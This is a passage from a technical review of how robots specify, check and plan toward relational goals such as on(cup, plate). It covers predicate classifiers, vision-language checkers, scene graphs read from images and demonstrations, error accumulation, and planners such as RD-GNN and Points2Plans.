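L = −[y log C(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − C(x))],

where y is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a scene in which the object really is inside, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The training set for each relation had 20,000 simulated scenes, half of them positive. Another 2,000 scenes tested the classifier on objects that did not appear in training. The choice of negative scenes largely determines what such a classifier learns. If every negative scene had the object on the floor, a network could succeed by measuring height alone. Förster and colleagues therefore included negative scenes in which objects floated just above the right place, sank into its surface, sat in the wrong container, stuck out of the right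 one, or were in the right place but collided with a neighbour.

One version of their classifier received only the two objects that the relation names. It tended to misjudge the scenes with a colliding neighbour, because the neighbour wasn't in its input. A second version also received every object within a metre, and was more accurate. So a relation between two objects can depend on a third, even though on(cup, plate) names only two. A decision tree, a simpler classifier that applies a series of threshold tests, did well on the training scenes but much worse on new objects.

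The labels came from a program, however, because Förster and colleagues generated their scenes automatically to get enough consistent data. Their networks therefore learned a definition that a programmer had written. Under that definition, an object that sticks out is not inside, so neither spoon in the 10 cm glass would count as inside it. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a definition from examples and apply it to unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't test whether ordinary users would give consistent examples.

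It also did not establish how few examples a checker needs. Förster and colleagues varied the number of training scenes for a companion network, which proposes where to put an object so that the relation will hold. With only 10 scenes, about half of the "inside" proposals worked for the version that used detailed object shapes, which is 76% of its best success rate of 64%.

### A vision-language model that answers questions

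A vision-language model can judge whether a relation holds without being trained on that relation. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such models as predicate checkers for a classical planner. A template turns each predicate into a question, so holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?". The model first answers questions about the whole visible scene, and the planner computes a plan from the answers. The model then checks each action's preconditions before the action and its expected effects afterwards. If a check fails, the model answers the questions about the whole visible scene again, and the planner makes a new plan.

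In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack coloured blocks, the stronger models were nearly perfect. When asked to reason before answering, InternVL3 78B judged "on" correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on task difficulty, and "left of" in 100%. The pictures show blocks of one size from a single viewpoint, so these words are hardly ambiguous.

Household scenes were much harder. The figures below are the ranges of accuracy over three levels of difficulty, without the instruction to reason first.

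| Model | On top | Inside | Next to | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84–94% | 67–94% | 52–73% | 53–59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92–94% | 80–95% | 52–63% | 38–54% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 24B | 87–94% | 84–100% | 72–79% | 67–73% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 54–64% | 56–78% | 29–32% | 40–74% |

Each model answered questions about the scenes that its own answers had led to, so the models did not all answer the same questions, and small differences between their scores mean little. The differences between predicates are more informative, since all four models did worse on "next to" than on "on top".

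Poor visual perception may not fully explain the accuracy of about 30%. Random yes-or-no guesses would be right half the time, so a score this low suggests a systematic disagreement with the answer key. The correct answers came from the iGibson 2.0 simulator, which has its own rule for "next to" that the question didn't hint at. A model that counts a cup 20 cm from a plate as next to it may be using a reasonable definition and still be marked wrong. Unusable answers could also lower the score, so ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation. "Open" has a similar problem, because a door that has barely moved can look shut.

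The household checkers were too unreliable to plan with. Averaged over the five best open models, the planner with a vision-language checker solved 46% of Blocksworld tasks but only 5% of household tasks. Models that chose actions directly from the image solved 9% of Blocksworld tasks and 34% of household tasks. If the checker marked a true precondition as false, the planner could reach a dead end, and if it marked a false one as true, the robot kept attempting an impossible action.

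The direct approach won in the household, but not because it saw better. InternVL3.5 38B solved 24% of the tasks there whether Merler and colleagues gave it real images or blank ones. It could apparently guess sensible actions from the written goal, the list of available actions and the notes about objects out of view. Both approaches used a vision-language model and neither used a goal image, so comparing them doesn't show how relational goals compare with goal images.

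Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. The planner's success rate fell from 47% to 44% on Blocksworld tasks and rose from 4% to 6% on household tasks. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may well do better, but visual skill alone would not show them how close two objects must be for a particular simulator to count them as "next to" each other.

### Blur, occlusion and poor light

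Irrelevant details such as poor light can also change a checker's answer. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) measured this effect on videos of people handling objects. The paper's system finds each object's outline and applies geometric rules to the outlines. It counts two objects as in contact if the measured distance between them is at most a set threshold. If one of the objects is hidden or poorly located, the system returns "unknown" instead of yes or no.

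Every answer also has a confidence between 0 and 1, which combines several measures of the evidence. One of them is how far the measured distance Δ is from the threshold:

q = min(1, |Δ − θ| / η),

where η is a margin of uncertainty. With a threshold of 5 mm and a margin of 10 mm, a gap of 6 mm gives a certainty of only 0.1, while a gap of 15 mm or more gives 1. A rule without this measure would reject both cups equally firmly, although a measurement error of 1 mm could reverse the first answer.

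Ziaeetabar degraded the videos in six ways, at five levels of severity, and kept all thresholds fixed. The score for a predicate is the share of frames in which the answer matches the reference for the clean video, with each match weighted by the checker's confidence. Clean videos scored 0.94 on average across all predicates.

| Degradation | Mild (level 1) | Medium (level 3) | Severe (level 5) |
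|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light or overexposure | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Low resolution | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Missing frames | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Errors in locating objects | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

A checker that was always right but only 47% confident would score 0.47, so the score isn't the percentage of correct answers. The severity levels of different degradations aren't directly comparable, so the table can't prove that occlusion is worse than darkness in general. It does show that moderate changes in light lower this system's score only slightly, while covering part of the scene can halve it.

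Scores fell least for relations that depend on rough position. Averaged over the six degradations, each step up in severity lowered the score for "around" by 0.043 and the score for "above" and "below" by 0.052. The score for "support", the closest equivalent to on(cup, plate), fell by 0.095, because support requires contact as well as position. Occlusion lowered it by 0.12 per level, blur by 0.09 and poor light by 0.06. When a robot places a cup, its own hand often hides the spot where the cup meets the plate, so moving the arm away before checking should help more than brighter lamps.

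Keeping the confidence values also helped when Ziaeetabar used the predicates to recognise what people in the videos were doing. Under moderate degradation, recognition was 74% accurate with confidence weighting and 64% without it. A robot that gets an uncertain answer has reason to look again from another angle before declaring the task finished.

### How errors accumulate

Even a good checker becomes unreliable when a goal contains many relations. If it judges each relation correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it judges all ten relations in a goal correctly is

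0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a model judges each relation correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a fully laid table with ten stated relations would fail the check 40% of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy for "on top" ranges from 84% to 94%, so its probability of judging all ten correctly ranges from 17% to 54%. According to Merler and colleagues, a single episode in *ViPlan* can require up to 120 predicate judgements. Even at 99% accuracy, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time.

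Repeated checks cause a different problem. Suppose the goal is only on(cup, plate), the cup is still on the table, and the checker wrongly answers yes 5% of the time. If the robot checks 20 times while it works, the probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A robot that stops at the first yes would therefore usually stop too early.

With a ten-relation goal, false successes are most likely near the end of the task, when the table looks almost right and a person glancing at it is least likely to notice the error. If one relation is still missing, the robot falsely reports success when it misjudges that relation and judges the other nine correctly. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%, per check, and 47% over 20 checks. If two relations are missing, the probability is only about 3% over all 20 checks.

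One remedy is to require three positive answers in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the risk for the single relation from 64% to about 0.2%. It also delays recognition of a real success, because a checker that misses 5% of successes gives three correct answers in a row only 86% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent, though. Twenty images from a fixed camera are nearly identical, and a shadow that looks like contact in one will look like contact in the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the checker would be wrong in all 20 checks or in none. The risk of a false success would then be 5%, and requiring three positive answers would not reduce it. Moving the camera between checks makes the errors more independent and the three-answer rule more useful. The calculations also assume that the robot encounters the checker's mistakes by chance, which is no longer true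 if a planner uses the checker to choose among thousands of predicted scenes.

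## How can a relational goal be read from a picture or a demonstration?

A user who wants the cup on the plate may find it easier to show the result than to write on(cup, plate). A system can extract a relational goal from a photograph of the finished scene or from a recording of someone doing the task. It has to work out which relations hold in the scene and then which of them the user wants. The second step is harder because a photograph shows many relations without indicating which ones matter.

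### Copying an arranged scene

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Robot Programming for Goal-Directed Manipulation in Cluttered Scenes*, had the user arrange real objects as they should end up. The robot records that scene with a colour and depth camera and later rearranges a different scene to match it:

1. An object detector, trained on 15 grocery products, proposes which objects are where.
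2. A program guesses each object's position and orientation, renders the depth image that each guess would produce, and keeps the guess that best fits the real one. It needs a 3D model of every object and the number of objects in the scene.
3. Geometric rules turn the poses into a scene graph with four predicates: exist, clear (nothing rests on top), on and in.
4. A planner looks for pick-and-place actions that produce the same relations from the robot's own starting scene.

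The rule for support is simple. An upright object rests on another object if its height above the table, z, is more than half its own height h:

z − h_table > 0.5h.

The centre of a 10 cm tall cup is 5 cm above the table when the cup stands on the table, and 5.5 cm above it when the cup stands on the flat part of a thin plate. An error of 5 mm in the estimated height could therefore make the program confuse the two cases. If the rule is satisfied, the program takes the support to be the object that overlaps most with the cup's base, seen from above.

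The robot then ignores the poses. To put the cup on the plate, it samples free positions that satisfy the relation and uses one that the arm can reach. To keep one object near another, the program attaches an invisible region to the second object, and the region moves with it.

The robot succeeded in all ten trials, two from different starting scenes for each of five tray arrangements. Each scene had four to six objects, including the tray. A person inspected the chosen grasps before the robot moved. Zeng and colleagues did not run the same trials with exact poses or a goal image, so the result shows that the method can work, but not whether it works better than those alternatives.

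The four predicates also determine what the robot copies. Suppose a photograph of the running example shows the cup on the plate, the spoon to the left of the cup and the glass behind it. The scene graph doesn't record that the spoon is on the left, because it has no predicate for "left of". It does include on(spoon, table), so if the spoon starts on the plate, the robot has to move it to the table, whether or not the user cares.

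### Learning goals from people's plans

A demonstration also shows what changed. *GoalNet* learns from 1,117 written instructions, each paired with a person's plan for a simulated kitchen or living room. It receives the objects and their relations directly from the simulator, so it doesn't have to read them from images.

GoalNet's training data list the relations that appeared and disappeared at each step of a plan. If the instruction is "put the shelf pillow on the couch", the goal is to add OnTop(pillow, couch) and remove OnTop(pillow, shelf). Given a new instruction and scene, a neural network predicts one relation to add and one to remove, and a classical planner finds the actions. The network is then given the new state and predicts again, until it predicts no further change or reaches 30 steps.

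GoalNet reached the goal for 46.8% of test instructions, compared with 37.0% for an earlier method that used hand-written features and rules. Success rose to 55.8% when training also used the full planner, which simulates side effects that a simpler simulator leaves out, but training was 13 times slower. Predicting only added relations reduced success to 41.6%, partly because some steps, such as putting an object down, are defined by a relation that ends.

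Recording changes doesn't fully separate the goal from the way the person reached it. In the paper's example for "fill water in mug", the plan ends with the robot near the sink, the mug in the sink and the tap running. All of these are changes from the start, but the user probably wants only a full mug. GoalNet's training objective favours small sets of predicates, and its planner can account for some side effects, but success is still measured against the changes in the person's plan.

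### Predicates learned from images alone

In both systems, people had already defined the predicates. Ajith and Chamzas let STRIPS-WM find its own. Its name comes from STRIPS, a planning formalism in which each action has preconditions and a fixed list of facts that it makes true or false. The training data are triplets of an image, an action number and the next image. The number might stand for "pick up the banana from place 3", but STRIPS-WM doesn't receive that description, or any labels for objects. It learns in these steps:

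1. An encoder turns each image into a short code. For the table-setting tasks, the code has seven numbers with five possible values each, which allows 78,125 codes. A predictor learns to compute the next code from the current code and the action. Another network has to identify the action from the codes before and after it, which discourages the encoder from giving every image the same code.
2. Every code that occurs in the data becomes a node in a task graph. Each recorded action becomes an arrow between two nodes.
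3. A constraint solver gives each node a list of true-or-false values, which are the learned predicates. It also gives each action its preconditions and effects. If x is the list before an action, the list afterwards is x′ = add ∨ (x ∧ ¬del), where "add" marks the values that the action makes true and "del" those that it makes false.
4. A classifier learns to read these values from an image.

During planning, the classifier converts the start and goal images into two lists of values, and a breadth-first search looks for the shortest sequence of actions that leads from the first list to the second.

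The solver has to learn when an action is impossible, but the data contain only actions that someone carried out. It could fit all the data by giving no action any preconditions. STRIPS-WM therefore treats an action that never occurred at a node as impossible there, but allows exceptions with a penalty. Without this assumption, the solver reduced both table-setting tasks to two lists of values, and planning success fell to 0%.

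| | Stacked blocks | Table setting, simulated | Table setting, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training triplets | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Actions | 18 | 70 | 64 |
| True task states | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Nodes found from images | 16 | 101 | 111 |
| States after the solver merged nodes | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Learned predicates | 9 | 35 | 35 |

With real images, the encoder gave some task states more than one code, so it produced 111 nodes for 71 states. The solver gave nodes the same list of values where this agreed with the recorded actions, and ended up with 71 lists. This merging helps with planning because a search over the unmerged graph cannot use an action from one duplicate node if it was recorded only at the other. That search solved 93.5% of the real-image problems, while STRIPS-WM solved 100%.

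Ajith and Chamzas obtained these percentages by checking plans against a hand-built graph of the recorded states, without using a physical robot. In the simulated table-setting task, longer plans succeeded less often, even though the learned predicates reproduced every recorded transition.

Ajith and Chamzas also tested a planner that used the same encoder and goal images but chose the action sequence whose predicted code was closest to the goal's code. Its success fell quickly as the required plans grew longer. Both planners received a goal image, so the difference can't come from the goal format.

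On a simulated robot arm, the classifier read the predicates correctly in 99.7% of images despite camera shifts and other disturbances, as long as every object was in one of the seven learned placement regions. If a failed grasp left an object in another of these regions, the system could look again and replan. If an object landed between regions, the predicate values became unreliable and the system could not recover. A goal photograph with a mug between two regions would presumably also produce unreliable predicate values.

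### What STRIPS-WM takes from the goal image

STRIPS-WM ignores lighting and small shifts within a region, but it treats every placement in the goal image as part of the goal. The search ends only when all 35 values match the goal. In one 20-action plan, the robot moves a banana out of the way and later has to return it because the goal image shows it in its original place. A user who cares only about the soup can's position cannot exclude the banana from the goal.

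The user also couldn't easily edit the predicates, because they have no names and don't correspond to individual object-and-place pairs. There are 35 predicates, the same as the number of pairs (5 objects × 7 places), but picking up the banana from the first place changes five of them at once. The seven places are also fixed regions of the table, so these goals are closer to a list of coarse positions than to a relation such as on(cup, plate).

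The choice of actions can make such a goal less strict. *Learning Discrete Abstractions for Visual Rearrangement Tasks Using Vision-Guided Graph Coloring* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2025) describes an earlier system that used four fruits, two red and two yellow. The designer of the actions had decided in advance to distinguish the fruits only by colour. An apple and a strawberry were therefore interchangeable, and a user who wanted the apple on the left could not express this with a picture. With real images, the system produced valid plans for 70% of problems in the four-fruit task and 94% in a simpler task with six states.

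### Scene graphs from vision-language models

Newer systems often use a vision-language model to write the relations it detects as a scene graph or as a planning problem in a formal language. Herzog, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Domain-Conditioned Scene Graphs for State-Grounded Task Planning*, compared several of these systems with their own. All of them started from a domain description, which lists the object types, the predicates and the robot's actions.

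Herzog and colleagues' system includes only the listed predicates in its scene graph. It detects the relevant objects and draws a box around each. For every pair of objects that a predicate could apply to, it computes how far apart the boxes are, finds the most similar pair in one labelled example image, and copies that pair's label. If the example shows a cucumber in a bowl, a cucumber box in a similar position relative to a bowl box is also labelled "in".

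The table gives precision (the share of reported relations that are true) and then recall (the share of true relations that the system reports). The Hanoi scenes show disks of different sizes stacked on pegs.

| Method | Cooking | Stacked blocks | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the state from image captions and detected objects | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.85 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4o writes the whole state as text | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.41 / 0.50 |
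| GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question for each possible relation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.36 |
| Herzog and colleagues' comparison of boxes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.91 |

A classical planner solved 94% of cooking tasks, 86% of block tasks and 65% of Hanoi tasks when the relations came from comparing boxes in the image, and 100%, 32% and 24% when they came from GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers. The scenes suit box comparison because the boxes' positions in a flat image are enough to tell the relations apart. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the stronger models in *ViPlan* were nearly perfect on simulated blocks, so GPT-4o's results probably understate what current models can do.

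The kinds of mistakes matter more than their number. In one cooking scene, the language model that worked from captions omitted a robot gripper that the object detector had found. When GPT-4o answered each question separately, its answers could contradict each other, for example by placing one disk on two pegs. For a predicate with two arguments, the number of questions also grows with the square of the number of objects, from 12 possible pairs for 4 objects to 90 for 10. A specialised scene-graph network made mistakes with the word "on", which can mean directly on top or anywhere higher in the stack.

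In all of these tests, Herzog and colleagues gave the goal in words and used the image only to find the starting state. They note that their system could read a goal image in the same way. It would then have to read both images correctly. If the two readings were equally reliable and their errors independent, the success rate might fall from 86% to about 74% (0.86²) for blocks, and from 65% to 42% for Hanoi.

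Mistakes in reading the goal are also harder to correct than mistakes in reading the current scene, because the robot can look at the scene again after every action but normally reads the goal only once. If it misses a relation, it accepts scenes that the user would reject. If it adds a false one, it does unnecessary work. If it reads one disk as being on two pegs at once, no scene can satisfy the goal.

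### Inventing new predicates

A domain description may lack a predicate that the robot needs. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose predicates, such as "no objects on top of the table", from images of a few demonstrations and the names of the actions. A search then keeps a small set that makes planning efficient. The vision-language model also checks whether the predicates hold, and the system treats an answer of "unknown" as false.

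In one experiment, six demonstrations showed a person wiping a table and throwing an object away. A robot then had to wipe a table in another room and put the eraser away afterwards. The eraser began in a bin, so the robot had to empty the bin first. Invented predicates like "no objects on top" helped it find the right order, but the goal used predicates that people had supplied, such as WipedOffTable and InsideContainer.

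VisualPredicator, a related system, has a model write predicates as computer code. It too begins with predicates for its goals, according to Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*. Their own system begins with none. The robot tries out its skills, which are ready-made behaviours such as stacking one object on another, and observes whether each attempt succeeds. It asks for a new predicate in either of two situations:

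- Its current model predicts that two attempts at the same skill will succeed, but one of them fails.
- A successful attempt and a failed one appear to change the same facts.

SkillWrapper gives a vision-language model two attempts, and the model suggests a predicate that would tell them apart. SkillWrapper then tests the predicate on all recorded attempts and keeps it if it explains them well enough. To plan, SkillWrapper converts a goal state into the predicates that are true in that state.

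This is a clear criterion for including a predicate, but it concerns the robot's skills. If it never matters to a skill which side the spoon is on, SkillWrapper does not need to invent "left of". Omitting that predicate would keep an accidental relation out of the goal read from the photograph of the cup, but it would also exclude a relation the user did want, such as the fork being to the left of the plate.

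### Which relations in the photograph count?

Even with a good vocabulary and a perfect checker, one photograph doesn't determine the goal. Suppose a system reads these six relations from the running example:

- on(cup, plate)
- on(plate, table)
- on(spoon, table)
- on(glass, table)
- left_of(spoon, cup)
- behind(glass, cup)

If six relations among objects hold in a photograph, any non-empty subset of them could be the goal, which makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible goals. The photograph satisfies all 63, so a robot can't rule out any of them from the photograph alone.

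Using the complete scene graph as the goal is easiest, but it turns every incidental relation into a requirement. Suppose the goal scene has a cup on a plate and a spoon to the left of the cup. If the spoon starts to the right of the cup, the robot has to move something. If the plate is at the left edge of the table, there may be no room for the spoon, and the robot may fail even though the cup is on the plate. A shorter goal avoids this work, but the system needs a reason to leave out each relation. Limiting the system to a small vocabulary of relations still leaves some out, but makes that decision implicit.

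### Several example scenes

If the user photographs several acceptable scenes, the system can keep the relations that hold in all of them. GoalNet likewise conjectures that several demonstrations would help an agent infer which predicates matter. If the spoon is equally likely to be on either side of the cup in each of five scenes, the chance that it is on the left in all five by coincidence is 1/32, or about 3%.

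The predicate checker's errors accumulate over scenes just as they do over relations. If it is 95% accurate and its errors are independent, it detects on(cup, plate) in all five scenes with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Requiring detection in at least four of the five scenes raises this to about 0.98, but the accidental relation then also meets the requirement with probability 6/32, or 19%.

Extra photographs help only if the incidental relations vary between them. The spoon will probably be on the table in all of them, unless the user deliberately puts it elsewhere. A right-handed user may also put it on the same side every time, and the system can't tell from five photographs whether that is a habit or a requirement. The rule also fails if the user would accept either of two arrangements. If the cup is on the plate in some photographs and on a saucer in others, neither relation holds in all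 of them, and the system would need a goal that allows either one.

### Contrast with the start

A photograph from before the task lets the system discard relations that were already true. If R(s) is the set of relations in scene s, the changes are

added = R(end) \ R(start), removed = R(start) \ R(end).

Suppose the cup started to the left of the spoon and in front of the glass, and the plate was to the right of the spoon. Then only two of the six relations remain, on(cup, plate) and left_of(spoon, cup). The second became true only because the person carried the cup past the spoon.

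A planner can detect this kind of side effect. If a plan for on(cup, plate) alone also leaves the spoon to the left of the cup, the system can omit left_of(spoon, cup) without changing the result in this scene. But the plan can't establish whether the user wanted that relation, which matters when the robot gets the same goal on a table where the plate is to the left of the spoon.

The "before" photograph has to show the scene that the user changed. The robot's own starting scene is a poor substitute. If the cup is already on the plate there but the spoon is on the right, the only missing relation may be left_of(spoon, cup), so the robot would treat an incidental detail of the photograph as its whole task. If every relation that was already true is discarded from the goal, the robot may also break relations that the user expects to last.

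### Asking the user

The robot can settle these cases by asking the user a question such as "Does the spoon have to be to the left of the cup?" The GoalNet paper supposes that people without training find it easier to demonstrate a task than to describe it in symbols, but answering this question requires no symbols. The robot only needs predicates that it can put into words, which rules out STRIPS-WM's unnamed values. None of the systems above asks the user such questions.

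Asking about every relation would soon become tiresome. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so asking about the left-right and front-back order of each pair could take 90 questions. The robot can ask far fewer if it first plans with and without a relation and asks only when the two plans end differently. For example, it doesn't need to ask yet whether the spoon belongs to the left of the cup if the spoon ends up there in both plans. But if the robot would have to move the spoon just to satisfy that relation, one question is less trouble than an unnecessary move or a badly laid table.

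## How does an agent plan towards a relation?

A goal such as on(cup, plate) describes an outcome, and the agent has to find actions that produce it. It can use symbolic search to chain together actions with known effects, then look for arm movements to carry them out. It can also use a learned model that predicts which relations will hold after an action, or learn by trial and error with a reward whenever the goal relations hold.

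### Symbolic search

A symbolic planner uses operators, which describe actions by their preconditions and effects. Two operators are enough to put the cup on the plate.

| Operator | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick(cup, table) | hand empty, on(cup, table), nothing on the cup | holding(cup) | hand empty, on(cup, table) |
| place(cup, plate) | holding(cup), plate clear | on(cup, plate), hand empty | holding(cup), plate clear |

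The planner can work backwards from the goal. Only place(cup, plate) makes on(cup, plate) true, and it requires holding(cup), which pick(cup, table) makes true. Placing the cup also requires a clear plate, so if the glass is on the plate, the planner adds two earlier actions that move the glass to the table. A programmer usually writes the operators, which define each action's requirements and effects, but STRIPS-WM learns them from images.

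None of this involves positions, but before the robot can act, a motion planner has to find a grasp, a spot for the cup and a path for the arm for every step. *Points2Plans* describes this combination, task and motion planning, as the traditional approach to long tasks. It typically requires both the operators and 3D models of the objects.

A plan can be valid as a chain of operators and still be physically impossible. Suppose two cups, each 8 cm across, must go in a shelf compartment that is 10 cm wide and open only at the front. The operator for placing a cup on the shelf requires only that the robot is holding the cup, so the planner proposes picking up cup 1, placing it on the shelf, and then doing the same with cup 2.

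If the compartment is 20 cm deep, this plan works as long as the robot puts cup 1 at the back, because at the front it would block cup 2. A motion planner that settles each step before considering the next can easily put cup 1 at the front, since both spots satisfy on(cup 1, shelf).

If the compartment is only 15 cm deep, no choice of positions works. Even in opposite corners, the centres of the two cups would be about 7.3 cm apart, and they need to be 8 cm apart. Changing the order of the cups doesn't help. The symbolic planner can't detect this from its operators, so the motion planner has to report the failure, and the system must look for a different plan or give up.

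Adding a predicate can move some of this geometry into the symbolic plan. *Points2Plans* uses Blocking(bowl, cup), which holds if the bowl prevents the robot from reaching the cup. The planner must then move the bowl first. Without such predicates, the system often tried to grasp objects that were still behind others.

### What can a scene graph leave out?

A scene graph of a whole building may contain thousands of objects, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the size of the graph. Planners therefore often work with a reduced graph. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) gives two conditions under which any plan found on the reduced graph also works on the full one.

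The first concerns prediction. Let κ(x) be the reduced version of a full graph x, and let f(x, u) be the full graph that results from action u. For any two full graphs x and s and every action u,

if κ(x) = κ(s), then κ(f(x, u)) = κ(f(s, u)).

If two situations look the same after reduction, taking the same action in both must lead to results that also look the same. It must also be true that if two sequences of events look the same after reduction, either both accomplish the task or neither does.

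In Sakçak and Verdoja's example, a robot must bring a mug to a desk without passing through one particular place. The full graph has three rooms divided into six places. The mug is on a table in one of these places, and the robot starts beside the desk in another.

| Reduced graph | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the desk | No, because it can't represent whether the mug is on the desk |
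| Merges all six places into one | No, because picking up the mug works only if the robot is in the mug's place, which the graph no longer records |
| Keeps the mug's place and the desk's place, merges the other four | No, because it hides whether the robot passed through the forbidden place |
| Also keeps the forbidden place separate | Yes |

The sufficient graph gives a plan with six actions, compared with ten on the full graph. The third graph's only problem is the forbidden place, so it would be enough for the plain relational goal on(mug, desk). How much detail a scene graph needs therefore depends on the task.

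This guarantee covers only what the full scene graph represents, and the graph leaves out much of the physical problem. In Sakçak and Verdoja's model, placing an object succeeds whenever the robot is holding it and is in the same place as the surface, whether or not the surface has room. For the goal on(cup, plate), a reduced graph could leave out a glass in the middle of the plate and still meet both conditions for the guarantee, provided the robot isn't holding the glass. The plan would also be correct on the full graph, but the cup would hit the glass. Preventing this still requires a motion planner.

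### Why yes or no is not enough

A symbolic planner uses the operators to find which action will make a relation true. A planner that samples actions and predicts their results has no such guide, and a yes-or-no test of on(cup, plate) gives every failed plan the same score of 0. With no gradient in the score, the planner can't use small changes to a plan to find out how to improve it.

The cross-entropy method doesn't calculate gradients, but it still needs some candidates to score higher than others. If they all score 0, its choice of the best ones is arbitrary. Suppose one random plan in 1,000 gets the cup into the gripper, and one in 1,000 of the continuations then gets it onto the plate. One complete plan in a million succeeds, so a round of 300 candidates has a 0.03% chance of containing a success.

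A subgoal cuts the search from a million candidates to about 2,000. The planner first looks for a plan that achieves holding(cup), then for one that achieves on(cup, plate), and each search takes about 1,000 candidates on average.

Probabilities let the planner rank plans even when none of them is likely to achieve the relation. For example, a trained classifier might give on(cup, plate) a probability of 0.02 after one plan and 0.10 after another, so the planner can prefer the second. This works only if the probability rises as the cup approaches the plate. A very confident classifier may output almost exactly 0 for every position off the plate, which is hardly more useful than a yes-or-no test.

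Partial credit is useful when a goal contains several relations. A table with seven of its ten relations in place then scores higher than one with three, although neither is finished.

Planning is also easier if each action is a complete pick-and-place movement, because the planner only has to choose where to put the cup. A plate 26 cm across covers about 9% of a table measuring 100 by 60 cm, so about 27 of 300 random positions would put the cup's centre over the plate. Even a yes-or-no score would be enough for this step.

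### Predicting relations with RD-GNN

Huang, Conkey and Hermans (2022), in *Planning for Multi-Object Manipulation with Graph Neural Network Relational Classifiers*, combined probabilities, subgoals and complete movements in RD-GNN. The system uses a graph neural network, which represents each object as a node and passes information between the nodes. It plans as follows:

1. A depth camera records the visible surfaces as a cloud of points, already divided into objects. An encoder turns each object's points into a list of numbers, and the graph network combines these lists into a latent state.
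2. A dynamics network takes the latent state and an action, such as pushing an object a certain distance, and predicts the next latent state.
3. A classifier estimates the probability of seven relations for every ordered pair of objects: left, right, behind, in front, above, below and in contact. With four objects, that makes 84 probabilities.
4. The cross-entropy method searches for the best push and the best pick-and-place movement separately, and the planner takes the better of the two.

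The planner receives a list of subgoals g₁ to g_H, one for each action, and chooses the actions that maximise

∏ₖ P(rₖ = gₖ | xₖ), for k = 1 to H.

Here xₖ is the predicted latent state at step k, and rₖ denotes the relations that hold in it. A plan's score is the product of its subgoal probabilities, so one unlikely subgoal can make the whole score low. For example, a plan with a 0.9 chance of achieving its first subgoal and a 0.2 chance of achieving its second scores 0.18, which is worse than the 0.25 for a plan with a 0.5 chance of achieving each.

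Huang and colleagues trained the model on 39,600 simulated pushes and pick-and-place attempts with blocks. They compared it with models that learned to predict the objects' poses, from which the relations were derived using a geometric rule. They measured performance by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

| Model | F1 for relations predicted before the action | F1 for relations read from the scene afterwards |
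|---|---|---|
| RD-GNN, trained on relations | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| The same, trained on relations and poses | 0.879 | 0.977 |
| Trained on relations, but considers each pair of objects separately | 0.678 | 0.971 |
| RD-GNN's design, trained on poses instead | 0.133 | 0.899 |
| Predicts poses directly from the scene and the action | 0.319 | not reported |

The pose-trained version of RD-GNN did fairly well when it was given an observation of the action's result (0.899), so the geometric rule can't be the main problem. Its predictions of where objects would end up were probably too inaccurate for the rule to work. For example, an error of a few millimetres can turn contact into no contact.

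The gap between 0.906 and 0.319 doesn't measure the value of relational goals. All the models were tested on relations, which RD-GNN had been trained to predict, and a test of exact placement might have favoured the pose models. Much of RD-GNN's score also came from training its predicted latent state to match the encoding of the scene after the action. Without that training, its F1 fell to 0.693.

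Huang and colleagues argue that goal images burden the user, who might have to arrange the scene to photograph it and would then hardly need the robot. This is a reasonable argument about convenience, but their comparison didn't include an agent with a goal image.

In simulated planning tests of 20 trials each, success fell as goals included more relations, which is expected because each added relation shrinks the goal set. The planner also made some use of the freedom that relations leave in how to reach a goal. To take apart a tower, it pushed a block away in one plan and picked it up in another.

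RD-GNN is weaker on the physical side of planning. Its search and its motion planner are only loosely connected, so the system sometimes must discard a promising action because the arm can't perform it. It also carries out the whole plan without observing the scene again. Huang and colleagues doubted that this would work for plans of around 20 steps.

### Longer plans with Points2Plans

The group's next system, eRDTransformer, added relations between objects and furniture, so a goal could specify which shelf an object belongs on. It also replaced the graph network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Points2Plans*, these earlier systems had to be trained on sequences of several actions and had been demonstrated only on tasks with up to three actions.

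*Points2Plans* learns from single actions and chains its predictions. A language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) turns the user's instruction into a goal and proposes sequences of actions, such as which cup to pick up first. A sampling-based planner then looks for the exact grasps and positions that maximise

∏ P(g holds at the end), over all relations g in the goal,

and rejects any plan in which the predicted probability of a Blocking predicate rises above a threshold at any step. In the shelf example, this can rule out putting cup 1 at the front, because the model can predict the blockage before the robot touches anything.

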